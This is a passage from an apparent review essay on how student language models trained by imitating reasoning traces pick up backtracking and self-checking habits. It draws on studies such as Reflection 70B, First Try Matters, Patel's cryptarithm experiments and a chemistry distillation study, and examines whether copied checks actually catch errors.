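Adding the base model's vector to the student made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as effectively as adding the student's own vector. Adding either vector to the base model had no such effect. The vector doesn't work by directly raising the probability of those words. It had a stronger effect than controls such as random noise and vectors for other kinds of step, although noise also produced some extra "waits".

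The base model already registers something about the text that comes before a change of direction, but it doesn't respond by changing direction. Imitation seems to have connected this existing signal to a new response, which Ward and colleagues call repurposing. This explanation falls between the claims that the base model already had the behaviour and that the student learned it from nothing.

The evidence comes from only one student, and the only measure was a count of marker words. The direction is often active where no backtracking follows, and the student sometimes backtracks without it, so it can only be one part of the mechanism.

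For this pair of models, the results of Ward and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Venhoff and colleagues report that steering can produce reasoning behaviours in base models, but with Llama-3.1-8B and the same student, their hybrid closed only 3% of the gap on MATH500. The methods also differ. Venhoff and colleagues searched for vectors that would make the base model write a given kind of sentence, while Ward and colleagues only averaged activations.

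Later work suggests that such a signal might reflect the model's confidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that when a reasoning model proposes an answer partway through a trace, a word such as "Wait" or "But" follows at least half the time. Steering the model along a direction associated with its confidence changed how likely that word was. If this holds widely, a student that learns when to backtrack is partly learning to act on a confidence signal.

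### New features or old ones

A more direct way to ask whether training adds anything is to compare a model's internal features before and after. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained the same base models on the same data, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. They then used a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. Each feature k has a vector for each model, and the relative size of the two vectors shows where the feature belongs:

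‖v_tuned‖ / (‖v_base‖ + ‖v_tuned‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 means the feature is almost exclusive to the tuned model. Most features were near 0.5 after either kind of training. But imitation produced many features close to 1, which appeared early and persisted. It also dropped many of the base model's features. Reinforcement learning mostly changed how strongly the model used existing features.

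The students trained by imitation also lost more performance outside mathematics than those trained by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after imitation on mathematics, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning. New features therefore don't necessarily indicate new abilities, and some may encode the teacher's phrasing.

Shi and colleagues also identified a few features that seemed to help the models trained with reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks. Amplifying these features in the base models corrected between 12% and 56% of selected questions that the base models had got wrong. They take this to mean that the knowledge was there but inactive. Most of these gains are less impressive than they look, because a model that abandons a wrong answer to a four-option question and picks another at random will be right a third of the time.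 Many of the reported gains are close to or below that rate.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) examines how activations change over a trace in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It finds that reasoning training reorganises how a model moves between internal states, and that transplanting these dynamics into base models improves their results on hard problems. This supports the view that base models lack organisation more than they lack individual skills, although the organisation again comes from a model already trained to reason.

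The choice of teacher may matter as much as the training method. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied students that learn from a teacher's scores of their own answers. This training added no new features and only changed the weight of those the student and teacher already shared. Imitating the same teacher's written answers also added none. The paper contrasts this with Shi and colleagues' imitation students, which learned from a separate, stronger model. Imitation may therefore bring out what a student already has when the teacher is closely related to it, and add something new when the teacher isn't.

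## Whether copied checks catch errors

### Reflection 70B

In early September 2024, about a week before o1-preview came out, Matt Shumer of the start-up HyperWrite announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". He had made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on synthetic data from another start-up, Glaive. The model description on DeepInfra's *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B* page calls the method "reflection-tuning" and says it teaches a model to detect mistakes in its reasoning and correct course. The model writes its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. When it has supposedly caught an error, it opens a reflection passage within the reasoning.

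Other testers could not reproduce the announced scores. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024), the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the model did no better than the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and much worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave testers a private version, which did better but still fell short of his claims. Users suspected that this version was Anthropic's Claude, but Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, denied it.

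A month later, Chaudhary traced some of the inflated scores to a bug in the evaluation code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives his corrected scores as 70.8% on MATH, down from 79.7%, and 95.2% on GSM8K, down from 99.2%.

Some transcripts hint at what the reflection passages did, which the scores don't show. In *Reflection is cooked*, Iaso asked a compressed copy of the model for 2 + 2. The copy answered 3, opened a reflection passage, said it had made a calculation error and changed the answer to 4. When Iaso asked how many r's "strawberry" contains, the copy counted two, then reflected and found three.

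Llama 3.1 70B can surely add 2 and 2, so the mistake probably came from the fine-tuning. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) shows the same miscount of "strawberry" and reports that Shumer used examples like it as training data. A student trained on such examples learns to write both the wrong counts and the corrections, unless the developer leaves the wrong counts out of the loss. It may then appear good at catching errors because it makes errors it has learned to fix. In the self-correction formula, first-try accuracy falls and the repair rate rises, while final accuracy may not change.

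### Testing whether a check does anything

Researchers can delete a check, alter its numbers or stop the trace before it, but none of these changes alone can distinguish a check that does nothing from one that soundly confirms a correct result. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* therefore also damages the working before the check. If the model then gets the answer wrong without the check but right with it, the check can affect the answer.

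They interrupt a trace straight after the step they are testing and make the model answer at once. They then record the probability of the answer that the model originally reached after its full trace. To damage a step, they change its numbers by up to 3, or delete the step if it has no numbers. Let P(c, s) be the recorded probability, where c is 1 if the earlier working is intact and 0 if it is damaged, and s is the same for the step itself. The step's score is

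½ (|P(1, 1) − P(1, 0)| + |P(0, 1) − P(0, 0)|)

Suppose the earlier working already settles the answer, so damaging the check only lowers the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.97. When the earlier working is damaged, damaging the check as well lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.50)/2, or about 0.26. The check works, although the answer didn't depend on it this time. The researchers treat steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative.

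On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps in traces from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, both larger models. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, a model calculates the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", repeats the calculation with more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every step of the recheck scored below 0.005.

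Most steps also had little effect in the 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. On AIME problems, the steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. The researchers didn't test R1 itself, so we can't tell from this result whether the student's checks have less effect than its teacher's.

When researchers planted errors in the earlier working, models sometimes ignored a correct check and gave a wrong answer. Steering the model's activations at the check's tokens corrected the answer in at most about 51% of these cases. At least some decorative checks therefore contain information that the model could use but doesn't.

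The scores may overstate how many steps have no effect on the answer. Because the model has to answer straight after each step, the method misses any effect a step has on what the model writes next. A "Wait" that leads to a better approach 500 tokens later would be counted as having no effect.

A pruning experiment supports the scores as a rough guide. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The researchers also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own traces, pruned in this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average reasoning length fell from 732 tokens to 488. (They describe this as a 66% reduction, but it is a third.)

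### How often a second look changes the answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a more direct measure: whether a model changed its answer after first stating one. The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and human raters accepted about 94% of its marks. The study counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

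More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2% of the total. This was true both of models trained by reinforcement learning and of students trained by imitation. The study included one teacher, R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1), along with its own student.

| Model | Training | First answer right | Final answer right | Net repair |
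|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | Reinforcement learning | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Imitation of R1-0528 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitation of R1 | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation of R1 | 62.3 | 65.1 | 7% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | Reinforcement learning | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19% |

Net repair is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong, calculated here from the averages that Kang and colleagues report.

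R1-0528 wrote about 30% of its tokens after its first answer and gained only 1.5 points from them, while its student wrote 25% of its tokens after its first answer and gained 1.6 points. The student also matched its teacher's odd habit of checking easy problems more than hard ones. Both stated an answer about 6.3 times per trace on MATH500, but only about three times on the harder AIME 2025. MiMo-7B-RL shows a similar pattern, so the habit may be common to reasoning models rather than learned from R1 in particular.

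R1, the teacher, corrected a larger share of its wrong first answers than any of its three students, even though the problems it got wrong were probably harder. This suggests that the students copied the frequency of R1's checks more fully than their effectiveness. However, Qwen3-8B, which also learned by distillation, corrected the largest share in the table. The differences are small enough that errors in marking the candidate answers could affect the comparison.

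Checking has some value even when most of it corrects no errors. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

The study also can't measure checks that a student makes before its first answer. If a student notices a mistake in its third step and fixes it, the study counts this as a better first answer.

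### Training on corrections

Kang and colleagues then tested what students gain from traces with more reflection. They started with correct traces that stated the right answer more than six times. To build six training sets, they cut the traces off after a different candidate answer for each set, from the first to the sixth, and had the teacher write a conclusion. Each set contained 28 million tokens.

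With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, students trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and reflection for only 0.3. With R1 as the teacher, the gain was 3.8 points, including 1.15 from reflection.

Kang and colleagues suggest that long traces help because they show several ways to solve the same problem. Another possibility is that the student models learned to check their work earlier, before stating an answer.

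Their next experiment comes close to testing the idea behind Reflection 70B. For about 6,000 problems, they had one Qwen3-8B trace that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. They varied how many of the correcting traces went into the training set, then measured how often a student followed a wrong answer with a right one:

| Training traces with a correction | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong answers fixed | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong answers fixed | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy |
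|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 26.9 | 4.1% | 44.1 |
| Half | 5.8% | 27.3 | 4.5% | 43.1 |
| All | 5.3% | 26.6 | 3.6% | 44.1 |

Thousands of examples of successful correction made neither student better at correcting itself. The errors in these examples were the teacher's own, so artificial mistakes can't explain the failure. A student may learn from a trace what a correction looks like, but not how to recognise the error.

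### Changes of direction

A model that changes its approach partway through a trace may have caught an error. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for such changes in more than a million traces from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o labelled the traces and found a change in about 6% of them. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14% of traces with a change and 33% of those without.

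This gap doesn't show that changing approach does harm, because a model is more likely to change approach when it is struggling. After the researchers controlled for differences between problems, the gap fell from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap could come from attempts that were already failing before the change.

They also report that R1 was less accurate after a change, at 20% against 54%. This is weak evidence about teachers, because Kang and colleagues measured 98% for R1-0528 on the same benchmark, so something in the set-up probably held R1 back. A separate analysis by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found changes in at most 0.25% of R1's traces, compared with 5% here.

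Prompting Qwen2.5-1.5B to reconsider its answers and try again raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected about 23% of its wrong answers but changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, a second attempt improves accuracy only if the model gets more than about half of its first answers wrong.

### Verdicts without evidence

Ordinary mathematics problems make it hard to tell whether a check follows from the working. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, used puzzles from a public competition with nine tasks. A program can solve these puzzles, so it could serve as the teacher. In most of the tasks, the student infers a hidden rule from a few worked examples and applies it to a new case.

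Patel wrote a solver for each task, turned its steps into traces and fine-tuned Nemotron-3-Nano-30B on them. The training puzzles used different values from the test puzzles. The table leaves out two tasks in which the new case uses an operator that doesn't appear in the examples:

| Task | Solver | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals, unit conversion, falling objects, word cipher | 100% | 99–100% |
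| Equations with a hidden operation | 95% | 83% |
| Bit manipulation | 99% | 68% |
| Cryptarithm | 71% | 1–7% |

In a cryptarithm, symbols replace the digits and the operator. For example, 34 × 12 = 408 might become KB ◇ RM = BTH. The student has to work out which digit each symbol stands for, what the operator does, and whether the numbers run backwards.

The student can't read off the digits one by one, because a single equation usually has many solutions. The solver guesses some digits, tests them against all the equations and backtracks when they fail. A version that made only forced deductions, without guessing, solved 1 of 659 puzzles. For the rest, a trace has to include the guesses and backtracking or state the right digits without a reason. This is what Patel means by saying that the search has no faithful left-to-right trace.

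Patel tried eleven trace designs, and none scored above 7%. When the traces narrated the backtracking, the student lost track of what it had tried and repeated itself. It reached the 7,680-token limit on 64 to 72% of puzzles.

The other designs also failed, but their traces show more about why. In one trace, the student needs a product that ends in 4. It correctly writes that 6 × 4 ends in 4, continues down the list, then concludes "none matches" and drops the right candidate. Patel checked 7,566 lines from 100 traces for this kind of error. In the most common type of elimination line, the arithmetic was always right, but the conclusion followed from it only 35% of the time. Depending on the type, conclusions were right on 16 to 57% of lines.

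Patel attributes the problem to imitation. In the training traces, a stock phrase such as "none matches" always follows the solver's own correct text, so it is true wherever it appears. The student can learn where the phrase usually appears without learning to compare the numbers. When it writes its own trace, it uses the phrase whether or not it is true. The training loss did not reveal this. In one run it fell to about 0.001, which suggests that the student had nearly memorised its training traces, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed in the same low range.

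These false conclusions do more damage than the redundant checks in mathematics traces, because a model that wrongly concludes "none matches" discards the solution, while one that repeats a correct calculation only wastes tokens.

To test whether the search was the obstacle, Patel gave the student the digit for each symbol and trained it again. Its accuracy on 42 puzzles rose from 3% to 57%. With half the digits revealed, it reached only 5%. The student could evidently do much of the remaining work. But revealing all the digits also makes the puzzle much easier, so the result doesn't prove that a student can't learn to search.

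The paper's title is too broad. Small models did learn from search traces in Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiments, though each step followed from numbers already in the trace. The competition's winners also got a student to search. They had it memorise 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols, each with a short list of the digits and operations that could produce it. In its trace, the student only had to recall a few candidates and test them against the other equations. This solution scored 92% across all the tasks, compared with Patel's best of 86%. Copied checks can apparently work when there are few candidates and the evidence for each fits in the trace.

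Patel's cryptarithm result could also depend on the token limit, which is about half the length of the AIME answers from Hu and colleagues' student model. Model size alone doesn't solve the problem, since DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 5% on 20 cryptarithms under the same limit without fine-tuning.

### Traces the student wrote itself

Bit manipulation also involves a search, but a shorter one. A hidden rule turns one string of eight 0s and 1s into another by combining up to three shifted or rotated copies of the input. Students trained on Patel's hand-written traces scored only about 5%. Patel already knew the rule when writing the traces, so they include correct arithmetic but give the rule without any search for it.

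Patel then had a student that scored 52.6% write its own traces. A program kept the traces with correct answers, and the student trained on them. Its accuracy rose to 65.6% after one round and 67.8% after two, although the second increase is within the noise. Patel argues that training on these traces helped because they record searches the student had actually carried out, so its conclusions followed from the evidence in the trace.

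That is plausible, but the program checked only the final answers, so a trace with a bad argument could still pass. However, a blind guess at eight binary digits has only a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

Familiar wording may also have helped. Patel found that the model normally opens a trace with "I", while some hand-written traces opened with "Bit" or "Group". The student could continue those traces accurately when given the start, but it never started one itself.

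Some of the improvement may come from finishing within the token limit. The share of attempts that hit the limit fell from 18.6% to 0.2%, a slightly larger change than the 15-point rise in accuracy. The student still got half the problems wrong when the rule combined three copies of the input, the case with the longest search.

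## Harder problems, new subjects and smaller students

Patel's students learned short searches but failed at long ones. Contest mathematics has a similar boundary. The 30 AIME 2024 problems range from ones a student can solve before any imitation to ones its teacher nearly always gets wrong.

### Four tiers of one exam

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted these problems into tiers by which models could solve them. Without any imitation, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved four easy problems more than half the time. Students trained on about 1,000 traces, such as s1.1 and LIMO, solved ten medium problems more than half the time. Nearly every model failed on four others, and the remaining twelve made up the hard tier. The team then trained the Qwen model on different numbers of R1's correct traces and gave each student at least eight attempts at every problem.

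| Training traces | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| About 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| R1, the teacher | 100.0 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 |

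A thousand traces were enough for students to do well on the medium tier, and the subject of the traces made little difference. Students trained on only algebra, only geometry or only logic puzzles all scored between 87% and 93% on that tier. Since students would learn little geometry from algebra traces, this is good evidence that they learned a general way of working. Short traces and traces from Gemini worked less well, and training on a hundred traces made the student worse than it was before.

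Sun and colleagues describe accuracy on the hard tier as rising with the logarithm of the number of traces and levelling off at about 65%. With one exception, however, the students they tested seem to level off near 50%. Scores stayed near 50% from 5,000 to 20,000 traces, and two students that other developers had trained on 114,000 and 800,000 traces scored 47.9% and 50.0%. Only OpenThinker2 reached about 65%, and its training set differed in more than size.

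Harder problems need more steps, and a student can fail at any of them. The team split one geometry problem into four sub-questions, which LIMO's student answered correctly 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. If the errors are independent, it should solve the whole problem 19% of the time, and it solved it in one of eight attempts. A second problem required a long calculation of a tetrahedron's volume. LIMO's student never got this calculation right, while QwQ-32B, a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, always did. In both cases a single step caused most of the failures, so a checking behaviour copied from another model would help only if it caught the error in that step.

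Extra traces mostly made the students more reliable. Increasing the number of traces from 2,000 to 20,000 raised the student's average accuracy on the exam from 59.6% to 63.8%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 83% to 80%.

The last column has zeros partly because the team chose the hardest tier for its low scores. R1's own failures on that tier are more informative, since a student can't copy a solution that its teacher doesn't find. One of the four problems is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The simplest method is to count the cases with one, two, three and four blue corners. R1 kept trying a more complicated method based on the rotation angles. It could do the count for four blue corners when asked for that alone, but on the full problem it often rushed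 to a wrong answer after a long trace.

Sun and colleagues attribute some of these failures to language models processing text as a one-dimensional sequence. Later models also process text this way but solve much harder mathematics, so this explanation hasn't held up well. The tier shows the limits of R1 and its students in early 2025. On AIME 2025, the team again found that 1,000 traces were enough for nearly all the medium problems and that accuracy on the hard ones improved slowly.

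### Small students and long traces

All of those students had 32 billion parameters. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on two kinds of solution to 7,500 competition problems. QwQ-32B-Preview supplied long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct supplied short, ordinary solutions. These are some of the average scores on five mathematics tests:

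| Student | After long traces | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |

In both families, long traces become the better choice somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The size of the teacher had a less consistent effect. The 0.5-billion-parameter student learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from one with 72 billion, but both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the larger teacher.

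DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did better than these results would suggest, but it had 800,000 samples to learn from, and DeepSeek built it on a model that already specialised in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that training on long traces disadvantaged a mathematical 1.5-billion-parameter model much less than a general one of the same size. A small student can evidently learn from long traces, but a few thousand of them may not be enough if it also lacks the mathematics.

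Li and colleagues address this by mixing the training data, with one long trace for every four short solutions. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's average to 45.9% and Llama-3.2-3B's to 35.1%, gains of 2.5 and 2.0 points over short solutions alone. Each score comes from one deterministic answer per problem, so gains of this size are uncertain. Qwen2.5-3B benefited more clearly from mixing solutions from a large and a small teacher, scoring 45.8% after training on the mixture and less than 40% after training on either kind alone. Li and colleagues suggest that a mixture stays closer to what the student would write on its own.

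A small student can also fail by never finishing. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this "formalistic long-time thinking", where a student repeats the teacher's patterns without the logic behind them. Asked for the probability that every man in a circle of five men and nine women stands opposite a woman, one student counts the arrangements, writes "Wait", starts to reconsider the effect of rotation, and then repeats the same half-sentence until it runs out of space. Another student, trying to describe a computer science degree without using either word, moves from "Alternatively" to "Wait" to "Or" and never settles on a description.

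The team trained four small models on Sky-T1, a set of traces from QwQ. Llama-3.2-1B's score on MATH fell from 33.0% to 19.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's MATH score barely changed, but its score for following instructions in English fell from 72.8% to 24.5%. The team also built traces with a tree search, in which one ordinary chat model wrote most of the steps and another reviewed them. The same two models improved on both tests after training on these traces, so small size alone can't explain the damage.

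Training after imitation can also cause looping. After imitating the tree-search traces, Llama-3.1-8B gave no answer to 5.4% of MATH problems and 1.7% of the English instructions. The team then trained it to prefer correct traces over incorrect ones, and these rates rose to 31.8% and 90.9%. Several changes to this second stage, including adding the imitation loss back in, brought the rate for English instructions back to about 2%.

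### Chemistry with fewer second thoughts

A student model trained on mathematical reasoning traces has usually learned most of the mathematics already. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) chose a task that their student, Qwen3-8B, could hardly do. Given the starting materials of a chemical reaction, it had to write the exact structure of the main product. The teacher, a strong open-weight model called Kimi K3, wrote explanations for 40,000 reactions.

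| | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens | Traces with at least one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before imitation | 11.9 | 100% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K3's training traces | 0.23 | 10.6% | – |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation | 0.27 | 12.6% | 31.0% |

The students in the Berkeley experiments wrote "wait" constantly and reasoned no better, whereas this student almost stopped writing it and became far more accurate. Its earlier reconsidering had helped little because it lacked enough knowledge of chemistry. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model still scored only 2.0%, even though 89% of its finished answers were in the right format, so format was not the main problem. Over half of its valid answers just repeated the starting material.

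The student learned, in part, how this dataset records reactions. For example, almost all the test questions about reductions leave out the reducing agent. Kimi K3, answering without seeing the product, usually concluded that nothing would happen and scored 2.6% on these questions. The student scored 31.3% because it had learned in training what product to expect.

The larger Qwen3.8-27B rose from 26.3% to 79.0% after training on the same traces, compared with 57.4% for Kimi K3. The traces therefore contained more than the smaller student could use. On reactions that form a new ring containing atoms other than carbon, the smaller student scored 0% and the larger one 42.7%. Part of the larger student's gain came from shorter thinking. Before training, it finished thinking within the token limit only 41% of the time, and it was right in 54% of those cases.

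Aneesh and colleagues then tested how easily the smaller student changed its answers. They told it that its answer was incorrect, whether or not it was. The student abandoned 31.0% of its right answers (fh in the self-correction formula) and corrected 6.3% of its wrong ones (dr), which takes accuracy from 28.7% to about 24%. A neutral request to review the answer left accuracy at 28.0%. Asking the question again would have changed more right answers (41.8%) but corrected many more wrong ones (17.2%), so the criticism made the student's answers less stable without making it search well for correct ones. An instruction to consider alternatives more than doubled the student's backtracking, to 0.66 phrases per 1,000 tokens, with no clear gain in accuracy.

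The researchers ran the pushback tests only on trained versions of the student, so the results don't show that imitation made it fragile. The student also saw its previous answer without the reasoning behind it, which makes a proper review harder. But the effect grew with later training on the student's own outputs, after which the same message lowered its score by 9.2 points.

The loss of backtracking may be due to how the training traces were written. Kimi K3 was given the correct product and asked for a concise explanation under fixed headings. Either condition could have removed backtracking from the traces, and Aneesh and colleagues didn't separate their effects. They also measured backtracking by counting phrases from a list that they haven't checked against human judgements. The result shows how closely a student adopts the habits in its training traces, but a chemistry teacher that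 had to work out the product might have passed on different habits.

### Trace length and human thinking time

A good reasoner should spend more effort on harder problems. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether students learn this from their teacher. The study covers 14 models: R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the six students that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, and six instruction-tuned models for comparison. All of them answered arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning questions from an earlier study that measured how long people took to answer.

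For each model, Hu and colleagues calculated the correlation between the logarithm of trace length and the logarithm of human solving time. The correlation was 0.64 for R1 and averaged 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.34 for the students. The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but their pattern of long and short traces resembled R1's no more than the instruction-tuned models' did. The researchers conclude that students trained by imitation copy the length of reasoning but not its purpose.

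They also divided each model's average trace length by its accuracy. The students' figure was about 2.44 times that of the comparison models, which the researchers read as a fixed multiplier that students apply to every problem. But they fitted this number to six pairs of models, using averages, so it says nothing about individual problems. A fixed multiplier would also leave the correlation unchanged, because

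log(2.44 × C) = log C + log 2.44

for a trace of C tokens, and adding a constant doesn't alter a correlation. Since the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.34, the students must have lengthened some traces much more than others.

The students became better at the tasks despite their poor agreement with human timing. Average accuracy was 85.7% for the instruction-tuned models and 90.0% for the students, with the largest gain on syllogisms, from 83.9% to 96.4%.

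Human timing is a reasonable test of whether a model divides its effort as people do, but a poor test of ability. A person may slow down on a sum because the digits are hard to hold in mind, which need not be a difficulty for a model that can write them down. A more useful test of ability would be whether the student spends its extra tokens on problems it would otherwise get wrong. The comparison with R1 is also uneven, since R1 is about ten times the size of the largest student. DeepSeek-V3, which is as large as R1 but isn't a reasoning model, scored 0.56. That result leaves little support for the claim that human-like effort comes from reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a continuing dispute over whether trace length measures computation at all.

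### Teachers with the same origin

The students in these experiments nearly all copied a teacher built from a different model. In August 2026, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, reported that a shared origin makes a large difference. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answer and the teacher scores every token y:

A = log p_teacher(y) − log p_student(y)

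Training makes a token more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. The results may not carry over to students that copy fixed traces.

Two models have the same origin here if both descend from the same set of trained weights. One student was the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. JustRL-1.5B is a same-origin teacher for it, because other researchers made JustRL-1.5B from that student by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Polaris-7B has a different origin, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. All of these models have R1's traces in their training history, so the comparison tests the effect of shared weights more than shared style.

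After training only on English mathematics problems, students with a same-origin teacher nearly matched their teacher in English and Chinese mathematics, on chains of linked problems, and in programming. Students with a teacher of different origin improved mainly on the kind of problem they had trained on. Light-R1-14B was a stronger model than the same-origin Polaris-7B but a much less effective teacher for the 7-billion-parameter student, which gained almost nothing from it on linked problems.

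In one run, JustRL taught the 1.5-billion-parameter student using only science questions and instruction-following tasks. The student's average on five mathematics tests still rose from 8.8% to 17.5%, close to the teacher's 19.3%. (The teacher's figure is slightly doubtful, because the paper lists the same five scores for JustRL and for a student that it taught mathematics.)

The difficulty of the training problems hardly mattered. Students did about equally well whether they trained on 25,000 problems the teacher always solved or 25,000 it never solved in four attempts. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that students learn the teacher's way of reasoning rather than its answers. That fits the finding that flawed traces can be nearly as useful as correct ones, although a teacher that only scores the next token doesn't need to reach an answer.

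To see why origin matters, the researchers compared the 16 tokens that teacher and student each rated most likely at every point. Pairs with the same origin agreed more at the start, and their agreement grew during training. For the other pairs, it stayed flat or fell. A same-origin teacher often differs from its student only by a round of reinforcement learning, so the student has a fairly small change to reproduce. In the main comparisons, teachers of different origin were also larger, which may have made them harder to imitate.

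A student that closely imitates its teacher also picks up the teacher's weaknesses. JustRL is worse at science than the student it taught, and after training with it the student scored lower on GPQA than before, whether the training questions were about science or mathematics.

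## What practice with feedback adds to imitation

A student trained by imitation practises on its teacher's text, but at test time it has to continue its own. In an invented example, the problem is 17 × 24. The teacher, which rarely gets a product wrong, would write 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, then divide 408 by 24 to confirm that the result is 17. The student first mistakenly writes 17 × 20 = 360, then adds correctly and gets 428. In every trace it has seen, the division at this point gives back the original number, so it writes "428 ÷ 24 = 17, which matches".

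If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it moves further and further from the situations it saw in training. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) calls this problem compounding error.

A rough model shows how much recovery matters. Suppose the student goes wrong at any step with probability e, and, once off track, gets back on track at any step with probability r. Over a long trace, the share of steps it spends off track approaches

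e / (e + r)

When e is 1%, that share is 9% if r is 10% and 50% if r is 1%. More traces from a careful teacher mainly reduce e. R1's traces contain errors and corrections, but the errors are R1's own. *First Try Matters* found that training on thousands of such corrections didn't make students any better at fixing their own errors.

Imitation also leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved, because the loss gives the first product no more weight than any other token, even though the whole answer depends on it. Reinforcement learning uses the student's own attempts, so it does penalise 428. However, in its basic form it gives every token the same score, including the correct 17 × 4 = 68, and the useful steps stand out only over many attempts. Thinking Machines Lab compares imitation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves come in positions a beginner rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning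 is like playing without a coach and finding out only whether you won.

### Habits first, then rewards

Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Llama-3.2-3B had done worse than Qwen-2.5-3B at Countdown because it rarely checked its work or backtracked. They tested this by teaching Llama these habits before reinforcement learning.

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt Countdown puzzles using specified reasoning behaviours. One set of traces combined backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Four more sets used backtracking, either alone or with one of the other three behaviours. Two control sets contained no reasoning, and one of these had placeholder tokens in its place. Another set showed all four behaviours but included only traces with wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 1,000 traces from one set, then trained it with 250 steps of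 reinforcement learning.

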